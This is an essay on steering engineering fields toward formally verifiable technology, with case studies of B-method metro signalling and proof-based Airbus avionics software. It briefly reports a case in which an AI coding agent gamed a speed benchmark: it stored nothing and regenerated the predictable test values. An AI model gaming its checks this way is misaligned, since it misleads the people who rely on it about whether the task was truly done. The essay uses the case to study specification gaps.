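# Can Funding Steer a Field Toward a Less Capable but More Verifiable Technology?

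## The question, the terms and how to judge a case

Engineers can often choose between two designs for the same job, one more capable and the other easier to prove safe. For example, a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein could use either of two controllers. The first follows a short list of fixed dosing rules, so an outside analyst can check every state it can reach and prove that it never exceeds the maximum dose. The second adjusts the dose continuously from dozens of readings. Patients do better on the second, on average, but its program is so large and complex that its makers can only test it and report the results. A hospital that buys the simpler pump accepts somewhat worse treatment in return for proof that one kind of serious failure cannot happen.

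Whole fields face this choice too. Governments, armies, regulators and companies have used money, purchasing rules, legal mandates and certification to try to move fields toward the option that is easier to check. They have done this in railway signalling, airliner software, operating systems, nuclear reactors and, most recently, artificial intelligence. It is unclear whether any of these methods can move a field that would otherwise have chosen the other option, and keep it from moving back.

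A successful attempt changes a field's paradigm, which is its way of building some class of technology, together with the tools, standards, suppliers and trained people that have grown up around it. A technology is verifiable if someone other than its maker can establish, by proof or analysis, that it has a stated property. The simple pump may be verifiable for its maximum dose but not for its battery life. The capability penalty is whatever users lose in performance, features, cost or time by choosing the more verifiable option. *Written Testimony of Caleb Watney* (2023), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes "confidential computing", which could keep an AI model's internal numbers encrypted during training and use, but with a "dramatic" loss of efficiency. The penalty has to be assessed case by case, and it may be zero or even negative, because the discipline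 that makes a program checkable may also make it cheaper to maintain.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets its specification, a precise written statement of what it must or must not do. The proof covers every input, while testing covers only finitely many, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) stresses, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried.

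The weak point is the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list-sorting program whose specification requires the output to be in increasing order, but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

The specification gap is the difference between what engineers specified and modelled and what matters in the world. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a requirement gap, where the written requirements differ from what people want, and a model gap, where the assumed surroundings differ from the real ones. One of the paper's cases has both. An AI coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values under labels. It made the store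 six times faster by storing nothing and regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand. The requirements did not say that the store had to keep whatever values a client supplied, and the test supplied values that a program could guess.

This gap has led to deaths. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm and overran the runway. Ladkin records that two people died. The brakes did not work for nine seconds after touchdown because the braking system had not registered the landing. A safety feature also blocked reverse thrust, which would be catastrophic in the air. According to O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook, the inquiry found that the braking software had operated exactly as specified.

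Smaller cases are probably much more common. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, for which an AI agent completed every required proof even though the code packed the message wrongly for all but the smallest key size. Ordinary tests with known answers caught the error. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately disabled a verified system's protection against duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification against the original specification.

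Tools can help people compare a specification with what they meant. In tests across four formal languages, a tool built by Amster and colleagues raised a language model's average accuracy at judging whether specifications were faithful from 80–84% to 88–93%. This narrows the gap between the specification and what people meant but doesn't close it, and Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that it is closed. Assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system has the property claimed for it, therefore requires both a proof and a reason to trust the specification. Such a reason is easy to find when the property is narrow and the system's surroundings are controlled, but much harder to find when the property is something like "causes no serious harm". A funder who pays for proofs of properties like that may get much less assurance than the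 word "proved" suggests.

### Why the better option can lose

The verifiable option might lose through lock-in even if it would serve everyone better in the long run. Lock-in is a state in which a technology's lead grows because it is already widely used, whatever its merits. The standard account is a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) starts with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everybody joins it, and small rewards to individual drivers for changing sides will achieve nothing.

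The model has two new technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them lean toward A and half toward B. Each buyer chooses the technology that gives them the higher payoff at that moment, and each technology's payoff rises as more people adopt it. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example in *Path Dependence*. A buyer who leans toward A initially gets 10 from A and 8 from B, a buyer who leans toward B gets the reverse, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. While neither technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, buyers follow their own tastes and the lead wanders like a running tally of coin tosses. Eventually a chance run carries the lead past 20. After that, even buyers who lean the other way do better with the leader, so every purchase widens the lead. The general formula for this threshold is (a − b)/r,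 where a and b are a buyer's starting payoffs from the preferred and the other technology and r is the gain per adoption. In Puffert's example, it is (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20. Arthur shows that with an unlimited supply of buyers, one technology takes the whole market with probability one, though nobody can predict which.

A second version, in which all buyers are alike, matters more for steering. A starts at 10 and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Beyond thirty adoptions each, B would be the better technology. But the first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next buyer, so no one adopts B. A young verifiable technology, lacking tools and people who know how to use it, may well be in B's position.

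On these numbers, waiting more than triples the total subsidy. A funder who acts before anyone has adopted A must pay the first buyer 6 to take B, then a little less each time. After twenty buyers, B needs no more subsidy, and the total is 63. If the funder waits until fifty buyers have adopted A, the first subsidy has to be 11, thirty-seven buyers need one, and the total is about 207. Arthur similarly argues that small subsidies will not bring back an excluded technology, while large ones may swing the market and drive out the dominant one. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) also concludes that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change the outcome.

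Two serious critics of the theory, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose case Puffert reports, argue that the owner of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money later, so a technology that really is better should find a sponsor. They also showed that the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, rested on dubious experiments, and they cite studies that put the rival Dvorak layout at most two to six per cent ahead. Puffert replies that sponsors need to foresee which technology will turn out better, and they usually can't when the technologies are unproven. That seems right as far as it goes, but a verifiable technology may still lose because it is worse. The keyboard dispute is a reason to be cautious about claims of lock-in, including the often-repeated one about water-cooled nuclear reactors.

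### The argument for trying

If the order in which technologies arrive has lasting effects, changing that order may be very valuable. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, made this argument for dangerous technologies under the name "differential technological development". He reasoned that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to ban everywhere, because there are many independent powers and surveillance is limited. But people have some influence over how fast different technologies develop and in what order, and he argued that they should use it to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that reduce danger, for example by developing vaccines before biological weapons.

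Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a general consideration for research funders and regulators. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses a new name for the same approach. They count substitutes among the technologies worth advancing. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on the joint paper, defines a substitute as a technology that delivers the same benefits as a risky one with less risk. A more verifiable way of doing a job could be a substitute, and so could guaranteed safe AI, a proposal to build AI systems that come with proofs of safety. The approach works only where someone can tell in advance which technology is safer and can also affect the timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable".

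Sandberg points out that when many funders judge a safer technology independently, it will get built if just one says yes, even if the others wrongly turn it down. Getting a verifiable technology adopted is harder, because adoption depends on thousands of users who each have their own reasons to refuse. Sandberg concedes that "not everything can be realized by grants".

The Institute for Progress, the American innovation-policy organisation that Watney helps to run, also objects to the whole approach, arguing that differential development in its original form considers only the risks of new technology and neglects the benefits of getting it sooner. This objection applies when the more verifiable technology carries a capability penalty. If the less verifiable pump treats patients better, steering hospitals away from it harms some patients, and anyone arguing for steering has to count them.

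### When a user switches

A user has reason to switch to the more verifiable option when

avoided failure cost + subsidy or penalty > capability penalty + switching cost.

The avoided failure cost is what the user expects to save because the verifiable option fails less often or less badly. The second term is any payment for switching or punishment for refusing. Switching cost covers retraining, new tools and rewriting old work.

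The levers, or means of steering, act on different parts of this inequality. Research funding shrinks the capability penalty by improving the verifiable option, but everyone remains free to ignore the result. With purchase, the subsidy in effect comes from a lead customer, a buyer large enough to specify a new method and pay for its first full use. A mandate penalises refusal. Certification can do the same when an authority keeps uncertified products off the market, or it can reward proof when the authority accepts it in place of other costly evidence. Liability raises the avoided failure cost. Users count the failures they would pay for themselves, so when the damage falls on strangers, this term may be close to zero until a court or a statute changes who pays.

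In an invented example that ignores switching cost, the rival is worth 100 to a user, the verifiable option is worth 80, and the failures it avoids are worth another 5. The verifiable option falls 15 short, so any subsidy above 15 would give the user a reason to switch. Now suppose the rival's value grows by 10% a year and the verifiable option's by 5%, while the avoided failures are still worth 5. The shortfall reaches 21 in the first year, so a programme that fixed its subsidy at 16 would already have lost its users. After five years, the rival is worth about 161 and the verifiable option about 102, which leaves a shortfall of about 54 after counting the avoided failures.

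Growth rates matter more here than the starting gap. If the rates are swapped, so that the verifiable option improves by 10% a year and the rival by 5%, then after five years the verifiable option is worth about 129 and the rival 128, even without counting the failures it avoids. The subsidy can then stop. Solar power has roughly followed this course. Sandberg notes that the price of a module fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped, so early support increased sales, which lowered the price. Sometimes it is better to delay most of the spending. The Institute for Progress judged that proving the security of all the software in critical infrastructure would have been horrifically expensive when it wrote, but that progress in AI could suddenly make it affordable. It advised governments to prepare their slow purchasing rules for that moment and hold back the main spending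 until then.

### Judging an attempt

An attempt at steering can end in one of three ways. The whole field moves if the verifiable option becomes the ordinary choice for new work, even among users whom nobody paid or compelled to adopt it. A niche moves if some group of users adopts the option and keeps using it while the rest of the field carries on as before. This typically happens where failures do serious damage or one buyer can insist on the option, and it still matters a great deal if the niche includes systems whose failure kills people. Nothing moves if adoption never spreads beyond the funded projects or fades once the support stops.

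Five questions help to place a case. The first is what the attempt made easier to verify, since a proof covers only its specification. The second is what users gave up for it, since they may have given up nothing. The third and fourth are who paid and who could refuse. Their answers show which terms of the inequality the lever changed, and for whom. The fifth is what happened when the support ended or the rival improved, which tests whether the inequality held without help.

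Even with good answers, it is hard to know what would have happened without the money. Watney told Congress that if America had left clean energy to private investors, there was "little doubt" it would be much further behind. He may well be right, but he offers no comparison. Funders also tend to pick fields that already look promising, which makes their money seem more effective than it was. Famous successes can mislead too. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their goal forward by perhaps a decade or more, but calls them bad examples because both drew on arms-race motives and a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. And if Arthur is right about increasing returns, one technology's victory is weak evidence that it was superior or that any particular grant decided the outcome.

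Comparing the choices of similar countries, firms or projects that the lever did not reach gives better evidence than most. Watching what users do when a subsidy or mandate ends and they are free to leave is better still. If they leave, the support was keeping them there. If they stay, the verifiable option may have become worth having for its own sake. But they may also stay because they have retrained their staff and rewritten their systems, and the switching costs that once deterred them from adopting it now deter them from leaving.

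## Paris metro signalling and the B method

In the early 1980s, line A of the RER, the express railway that crosses Paris, was the most overloaded line in the city. Trains ran two and a half minutes apart, and drivers relied on signals beside the track. Cutting the interval to two minutes would raise capacity by 25% and save the cost of building another line. To do this, RATP, the Paris transport operator, and SNCF, the national railway, ordered a system called SACEM. A computer on each train would calculate its position and safe speed, and apply the emergency brake if the driver went too fast. SACEM was the first French railway system to give software a safety-critical role, according to Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, who interviewed the builders and RATP for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993).

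### Doubts about SACEM

GEC Alsthom, the lead builder, realised that nobody could test such software exhaustively and decided to prove parts of it as well. For each procedure, engineers wrote down what had to be true before it ran and what would be true afterwards, then proved by hand that the code led from one to the other. They found bugs this way, some of them dangerous. But this produced many separate proofs about small pieces of code, and RATP wanted to know whether the pieces fitted together. A team of ten, some of them from RATP and SNCF, wrote a new mathematical specification of the main functions from the top down and compared it with the existing proofs.

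Craigen and colleagues report that the comparison turned up 15 to 20 differences. In RATP's own account, *25 years of formal methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin (2016) recalls that trials on the track had revealed unsafe behaviour after validation had supposedly finished, and that proof then exposed bugs the test campaigns had missed. Bonvoisin's slides of the same title put the number of unsafe scenarios at about twenty, all corrected before full service began in 1989. The number of unsafe bugs may have been lower, since a "difference" need not be dangerous and Bonvoisin was looking back on a method that RATP had promoted for decades. Even a few would have mattered on a line carrying 60,000 passengers an hour.

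Craigen and colleagues put the work at 120,000 hours for 9,000 lines of verified code, or about thirteen hours a line, and GEC Alsthom saved nothing on testing. If RATP wanted proof on its next metro line, it needed a way to build the proof along with the software, and tools to automate most of the work.

### Money, then a mandate

Jean-Raymond Abrial, one of the experts who had worked on SACEM, had devised the B method. In 1993 RATP began paying to turn an early tool for it into an industrial product, Atelier B. Lecomte (2021), in *The Big Picture*, puts the programme's cost at €3 million over five years, shared between RATP, the French railways and INRETS, a state transport research institute. In 1995 RATP imposed the method on Matra Transport International, which was building the train protection software for Météor, the driverless metro now known as line 14.

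RATP was therefore a lead customer, and Matra could refuse it only by giving up the work. CLEARSY, the company that now develops Atelier B, acknowledges in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the tool would not exist without RATP.

### From specification to code

Development in B starts with an abstract machine, a mathematical description of the software. The machine has variables for what the software must store, operations that change them, and an invariant, a statement about the variables that must always hold. The Atelier B tool generates proof obligations from the machine. These are formulas that, once proved, show that the invariant holds at the start and that every operation preserves it.

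Météor's trackside computers send each automatic train a target, a point on the line that it must not pass. A toy version of this needs two variables, the train's position p and its limit L, and the invariant p ≤ L. One operation moves the train forward by a distance d, and the machine allows it only if d ≤ L − p. The proof obligation is then:

if p ≤ L and d ≤ L − p, then p + d ≤ L.

Adding p to both sides of d ≤ L − p gives p + d ≤ L, which proves the obligation for every position, limit and move. If an engineer had mistakenly written the condition as d ≤ L, a train at 60 metres with a limit of 100 could move 50 metres and end up at 110. The obligation would then be false, so every attempt to prove it would fail, and the engineer would have a reason to look for the mistake before any code existed.

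The next step is refinement, which replaces the abstract machine with one closer to a real program. The new machine might store only the remaining distance, r. An extra condition, r = L − p, links the two versions. *BARReL* (Bergeron and Trélat, 2026) calls this a gluing invariant. The new machine moves the train by subtracting d from r, provided that d ≤ r. The engineer has to prove that the two versions still agree after the move, which means proving that r − d = L − (p + d). This follows directly from r = L − p.

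Engineers repeat the process until the design contains only instructions with a direct equivalent in an ordinary programming language. A translator then generates the code, which for Météor was in Ada, a language the US military had sponsored.

None of this establishes that L is in the right place or that the brakes work. Lecomte describes another train protection program, which engineers had copied from an older system of wired logic. They proved that the whole program met its specification, but the train could not stop precisely at the station because the specification did not ensure that it would. Lecomte attributes Météor's success partly to the work its engineers did on the whole system before they specified the software.

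### The vital coded processor

The proof also assumes that the computer executes the program correctly. If an electrical fault flipped one bit of p, a position of 60 could become 28. The proved program would then allow a move of 72 metres, and the train would stop 32 metres beyond its limit.

SACEM's designers guarded against such faults with the vital coded processor, a way of storing numbers that makes hardware errors detectable. In a simplified version, the computer multiplies every value by 97 and adds a small signature specific to that variable. A position of 60 with a signature of 3 becomes 5,823, and a move of 20 with a signature of 11 becomes 1,951. Their sum is 7,774, or 80 × 97 + 14, and the remainder, 14, is the sum of the two signatures. A single flipped bit changes the total by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 97, so the remainder is wrong. The remainder is also wrong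 if the processor fetches a variable with a different signature.

Engineers can work out the correct remainders from the program before it runs. If the check fails, the equipment goes to a safe state and the train brakes. This toy check would miss a random error about once in 97 times, but a real system uses much longer codes, and with n-bit signatures the chance of a miss is below one in 2ⁿ. The same check catches some errors made by the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The extra arithmetic at every step slows the processor.

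### The size of the proof

*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes a model of 1,150 components and about 115,000 lines of B. The model produced 27,800 proof obligations, and the developers proved them all. The generated program was 86,000 lines of Ada; RATP's figure of 150,000 includes data.

Atelier B's automatic prover handled most of the obligations. Mentré (2014), in *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, reports that people had to guide the proof of 8.1% of them, or about 2,250, which took 7.1 person-months. A later project, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, had nearly twice as much code, at 158,000 lines of Ada, but needed a third less human effort on proof. People had to help with only 3.3% of its 43,610 obligations, which took 4.6 person-months. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal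 Method in Industry*, report that 17% of obligations need human help in a typical on-board system.

Writing the specification can take more work than proving the software correct. On New York's Canarsie line, by Mentré's figures, engineers spent 28 person-months, about half the total, turning the requirements into mathematics. They spent nine each on refinement, interactive proof and functional testing, so proof took about a sixth of the total.

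Using B meant almost no loss of capability for passengers, since line 14 was the first fully automatic metro in Paris. Developers, however, had to learn to think in abstractions and to keep the safety software simple, because B could not express timing constraints or processes running side by side. In return, Matra dropped unit tests, which check single pieces of code, and integration tests, which check that the pieces work together, and kept only functional tests of the finished software.

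### How good is the record?

The most often repeated claim about line 14 comes from employees of CLEARSY, the tool's vendor. Lecomte and colleagues say that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either in the later tests or since the line opened in October 1998. Boulanger and Gallardo, however, report that RATP did not rely on Matra's proof and ran a separate validation, with its own models and more than 5,000 tests. This produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. The developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

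Both accounts could be true. Some anomalies may have been in versions whose proofs were unfinished, and others may have come from specifications that the proved code correctly implemented. But "no bugs after proof" clearly doesn't mean that independent testers found nothing to correct. CLEARSY quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP as saying in April 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time", which is probably about right.

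Bonvoisin, writing for the customer rather than the vendor, reported in 2016 that the software had never needed any modification since the line opened. The line had then carried passengers without drivers for eighteen years. This record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much B contributed, because Bonvoisin also reports no unsafe behaviour in 26 years from SACEM, whose code GEC Alsthom wrote first and verified afterwards.

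The prover also needs checking. Engineers on the typical project that Lecomte and colleagues describe added 3,000 mathematical rules to help it. The tools could prove 85% of these automatically, but people had to write out arguments for the other 450 or so, which a third party reviewed. Bergeron and Trélat found an invalid rule supplied with a recent edition of Atelier B and used it to prove a contradiction. They do not suggest that any metro's proof relied on it. Their remedy is to translate B's proof obligations into Lean, a proof assistant in which a small central program checks every step.

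### When RATP could no longer insist

Two changes weakened RATP's position in the early 2000s. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software that appeared in 2001, highly recommended formal methods for the two highest safety levels but still allowed suppliers to rely entirely on tests. European procurement law, which protects competition between bidders, prevented RATP from demanding B by name, because only Alstom and Siemens, which had taken over Matra's business, were using it. RATP therefore asked in its tenders for B or another method with "equivalent proving capacity", which the bidder had to demonstrate.

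Alstom and Siemens continued to use B. Some of their competitors chose semi-formal tools such as SCADE, which generate code from precise diagrams but do not by themselves prove it safe. RATP paid for a new set of proof tools that worked on this kind of software, instead of settling for semi-formal tools alone. It supplied the proof tools to Ansaldo for part of line 3 and to Thales for the interlockings on four lines. An interlocking is the equipment that stops signals and points from sending two trains into each other's path. Both firms could keep their usual development process and add the proof at the end.

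From 2010 RATP did the proving itself, using a method called PERF that translates a supplier's finished code into a formal model and checks the model against safety requirements. According to Bonvoisin, every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed. RATP wanted proof to succeed, but this finding is better evidence than line 14's clean record because it compares proof with testing on the same software. Bonvoisin adds that replacing validation tests with proof of the finished code cut the overall validation workload by about 25%. The first use saved nothing compared with conventional checking, and the savings came when the software changed and RATP had to check it again.

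So the support never really ended. RATP could no longer impose a method, but it took on more of the cost and work of proof. Suppliers could now refuse to use B, but refusing no longer exempted their software from proof.

### Why the method stayed mostly in metros

B spread beyond Paris through its two main suppliers, Alstom and Siemens. Lecomte and colleagues say that Alstom's Urbalis 400 system, which contains software developed with B, equips more than 100 metros and holds a quarter of the market for radio-based train control. CLEARSY's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022) claims that B is used in over 30% of the world's automatic metros. These are the vendor's figures, although *Software is infrastructure* (2025) also puts the number of lines at more than 100. Most of these metros are in cities where RATP had no say. Both firms reuse their B models from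 one line to the next, so lock-in within them probably now favours the verifiable option.

Other industries have mostly not adopted B. Lecomte and colleagues report that companies adopt formal methods when a standard or a customer requires them, or when they make a process about ten times faster. The objections they heard included "we do not recruit PhD" and the complaint that such methods suit trains, which move in one dimension, but not planes. They also blame B itself, which removes most of the tests around which companies organise their work and needs a new code generator for each new kind of hardware. B was used for some smart card work while security certification required formal methods at a fairly modest level. A later version of the criteria required them only at a higher level, which reduced the need for B.

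Formal methods should in theory be economically attractive. *Software is infrastructure* cites a European railway project that calculated their benefits at about five times their cost. But this was a projection, and a supplier will give less weight to savings that go mainly to the operator.

In the early 1990s GEC Alsthom used B on main-line railways for KVS, a system that checks the speed of SNCF trains, though Craigen and colleagues note that the developers sacrificed part of the proof to meet their deadlines. The number of suppliers has probably been a bigger obstacle than deadlines. A metro operator can buy the control system for a closed line from one supplier, but main-line trains run on equipment from many, and no single buyer can impose a method on the whole system. Ferrari and ter Beek (2021), in *Formal Methods in Railways*, explain that the European train control standard, ETCS,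 sets detailed requirements so that all this equipment works together. RATP had a smaller version of this problem when it made some of its equipment interchangeable between suppliers. Bonvoisin writes that industrial secrecy then made it very difficult to guarantee that the safety case was complete.

Main-line railways have adopted B's language more easily as a way of checking data. Signalling software depends on tables that record where every signal, slope and set of points lies, and a wrong entry can make a correct program fail. Checking 100,000 such items against 1,000 rules used to take people more than six months. Lecomte and colleagues report that a computer does it in minutes once engineers have written the rules in B's mathematical language. Suppliers don't have to change how they write software, and SNCF planned to use the tools on its main lines for ten years. *Validating ETCS Data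 with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) applies this method to ETCS trackside data and sketches how language models could be added to the process.

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), known as EN 50716, replaced EN 50128. National bodies have been phasing out the old standard; the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), cancelled it from 30 October 2026. Ansys, which sells SCADE, says the new standard extends the provisions on formal methods to the two lower safety levels. A draft amendment, listed in Estonia as EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), clarifies the provisions on artificial intelligence but does not relax them, on the grounds that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical systems are still at an early stage.

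## Proof in place of tests in airliner software

RATP got proof by demanding it from its suppliers. Since 2011, aviation regulators' software standard has let aircraft makers prove some things about their software instead of testing them, though it doesn't require proof. By then Airbus had been doing this for nearly a decade under a special arrangement with the authorities, and had found that proof took less work than testing.

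### What the regulators ask for

The standard for airliner software is DO-178, known in Europe as ED-12. It sets objectives and leaves the methods largely to the maker. Each piece of software gets a level based on the worst its failure could do, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Engineers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones that describe single functions, and then into code. At each step they must show that the result agrees with the previous one.

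Moy and Ledinot (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. One reason is that requirements for structural coverage, a measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, become stricter as the software's assurance level rises.

As an invented example, a rule might release the spoilers if the wheels are spinning, or if the left and right landing gear are both compressed. Level C only requires every statement to run, so one test in which the spoilers come out is enough. Level B also requires a test in which they stay in. Level A requires "modified condition/decision coverage", which means showing that changing each of the three conditions alone can change the outcome. This takes four tests. The spoilers should come out when the wheels are still and both sides are compressed. They should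 stay in when the wheels are still and only the left side is compressed, or only the right. They should come out when the wheels are spinning and only one side is compressed. A rule with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, and a flight-control program contains a great many rules.

The system works well. Moy and Ledinot wrote that since DO-178B, the previous edition, appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. The 1993 Warsaw accident is no exception, because the braking software met its specification. Proof is best at catching departures from requirements, which testing was already keeping out of aircraft. The cost of the failures it could prevent was therefore small, so the main justification for using proof had to be the work it saved.

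### Credit for a proof

A regulator gives a technique certification credit when it accepts the technique's results as evidence for a required objective. Without that credit, a maker who proves a function correct still has to pay for the tests. Under DO-178B, Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept its proofs as an alternative method. DO-178C, issued in late 2011, came with a supplement, DO-333, which says formal methods may be "the primary source of evidence" for many objectives.

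A proof covers every input, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the code it ran. But structural coverage also exposes missing requirements and stray code, and DO-333 asks for four other checks in its place:

- The maker proves each requirement in full and justifies every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements specify an output for every possible input.
- The outputs depend only on the inputs that the design says they should.
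- People review the code for anything that serves no requirement, because no practical tool can find all of it.

For the spoiler rule, the second check would catch a specification that omitted the case where only one side is compressed, but not one that gave the wrong behavior for that case. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement, and that errors in software already in service tend to be in the requirements.

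Proof also cannot replace all testing. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, an account of Airbus's experience up to 2009, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues expect that DO-178 will always require makers to run the program on the real computer. They add that makers usually develop a new aircraft's flight-control hardware and software together, so the huge software test campaigns also find hardware faults. A maker who replaces those tests with proofs loses some of that benefit.

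### Unit proof

Airbus has used proof in place of some unit tests since 2002. During detailed design, an engineer writes a contract for each function, stating what must be true before and after it runs, as GEC Alsthom's engineers did for SACEM. An engineer then writes the function in C, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the code meets the contract, sometimes with human help. Airbus engineers write the code in the ordinary way and prove it afterwards, which changes the existing process much less than the B method does.

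Airbus used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because the tool can repeat the proof when the code changes, but they give no figure. Unit proof covers only small pieces of a program. According to Souyris and colleagues, no cost-effective technique in 2009 could prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements, so Airbus still relied on tests to check that the pieces worked together.

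Dassault did publish a figure for the work saved. Its engineers used proof experimentally on the flight-control software of Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines, to show that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred assumptions in the design. Checking these by hand took about a person-month for every release. Setting up the tools took about as long but was only needed once, so the savings would begin with the second release. The proofs replaced human analysis rather than tests, since Dassault had never tested for these problems.

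The paper's evidence is not independent, because its writers worked for the two aircraft makers, for verification companies and for ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. But Airbus kept using unit proof on successive aircraft when it could have gone back to testing, and it later built its own languages for writing contracts that tools can turn into proofs or tests.

### Programs that are easy to analyse

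These tools depend on a style of programming that French engineers had adopted partly for other reasons. Lustre, a language from French public research in the 1980s, describes a program as a set of equations that the computer solves once per cycle. For example, the equation

y = 0.9 × (previous y) + 0.1 × x

smooths a jumpy sensor reading, x. Languages of this kind are called synchronous, because everything happens in step with the cycle. A Lustre program cannot contain a loop that might run forever, or ask for more memory in mid-flight, so each cycle needs a limited amount of time and memory. SCADE, the diagram tool that some metro suppliers chose instead of B, is based on Lustre. If the regulator accepts its code generator as reliable, the maker can check the diagrams and skip unit tests of the code.

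Astrée, an analyser from French academic research, checks programs for run-time errors, such as a division by zero or a number too large for its storage. It uses abstract interpretation, which replaces a program's exact behaviour with a simpler approximation that includes everything the program could do. The simplest form of abstract interpretation calculates with ranges instead of single values.

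Suppose that x in the equation above always lies between −10 and 10, and that y starts at 0. After one cycle, y lies between −1 and 1, and after two, between −1.9 and 1.9. Following every cycle of a long flight would take too long, so the analyser tries a limit and checks whether one more cycle could break it. A limit of 8 fails, because 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2, but 16 holds, because 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 10 = 15.4. This proves that y stays between −16 and 16 for as long as the program runs.

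Suppose the next line multiplies y by 3,000 and stores the result in a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The analyser calculates a maximum of 48,000 and raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because y never exceeds 10 and so the result never exceeds 30,000. An analyser with a better mathematical description of this kind of filter would find the limit of 10 and raise no alarm.

False alarms matter because an engineer has to investigate each one. Astrée's designers reduced them by specialising the tool for control programs generated from SCADE or its Airbus predecessor, SAO. Souyris and colleagues report that it analysed programs of 500,000 lines with almost no false alarms, and quickly enough for industrial schedules. It is likely to produce more false alarms on programs outside that family. Airbus did not regard Astrée as an alternative to testing, so the tool's benefit to the company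 differed from that of unit proof.

Proofs about C code are only useful if the compiler translates the code correctly. Makers usually restrict the compiler's optimisations, so that people can trace the machine code back to the source, and test the result. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy developed at Inria, the French public research institute for computing, comes with a proof that the program it produces behaves the same way as the source code. Airbus was considering it in 2009, along with tools that check each translation separately. A verified compiler could let makers use more optimisations safely, so the more verifiable software could also run faster.

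Public money paid for much of the research. Souyris and colleagues list seven projects, including DAEDALUS, which the European Union funded from 2000 to 2002, and a French national project on Astrée from 2003 to 2005. They do not give the budgets, so nobody can use their account to compare the public cost with Airbus's savings.

### What engineers gave up

Engineers gave up recursion, unbounded loops, memory allocation during flight and some features of C. These restrictions would seriously hamper someone writing a web browser, because the size of a page isn't known in advance, but they hardly limit a flight-control program, which repeats much the same calculation many times a second and must always finish on time. On the most critical Airbus systems, engineers fix the order of tasks at design time and give each task a fixed amount of memory for its stack. Other tools then calculate upper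 limits on each task's running time and memory use. Even if nobody intended to prove anything about the program, a risk of running out of memory during a landing would be unacceptable.

Airliner software therefore lost almost no capability, and most of that loss came before proof was introduced. This makes it an encouraging case but a poor guide to fields where the restrictions would take away something users want.

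### Why few others followed

Any aircraft maker could keep testing instead of using proof, and formal methods remained a niche in software as a whole. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 practitioners and researchers, mostly in Europe and North America. Respondents generally intended to use formal methods more than they had before, which suggests that they found the methods useful, but they also found them hard to use. They saw skills, education and scaling up to large systems as key difficulties. The results closely matched those of a 1993 survey. People who answer questions about formal methods are probably keener on them than most engineers, so the wider profession may be less willing to use them.

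Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, attribute the limited use of formal methods to upfront costs and savings that are hard to demonstrate. Formalising requirements may take about 30% of a project's time before anyone writes code. Changing the development process also slows production at first, and no general study compares processes well enough to convince a manager that the change will save money. Most tools are research prototypes, and the well-maintained ones are often expensive, probably because they have few buyers. High prices also keep buyers away, which looks like a mild form of lock-in.

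Huisman and colleagues add that many of the success stories depended on one academic working hard to adapt a tool to one company's software. Unlike most software companies, Airbus had a permanent group doing this work and a regulator that already made it pay for exhaustive tests. Certification credit is valuable only if the evidence it replaces is compulsory and expensive. A company that makes phone apps can choose to test less, so a proof saves it very little.

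### Machine learning in the cockpit

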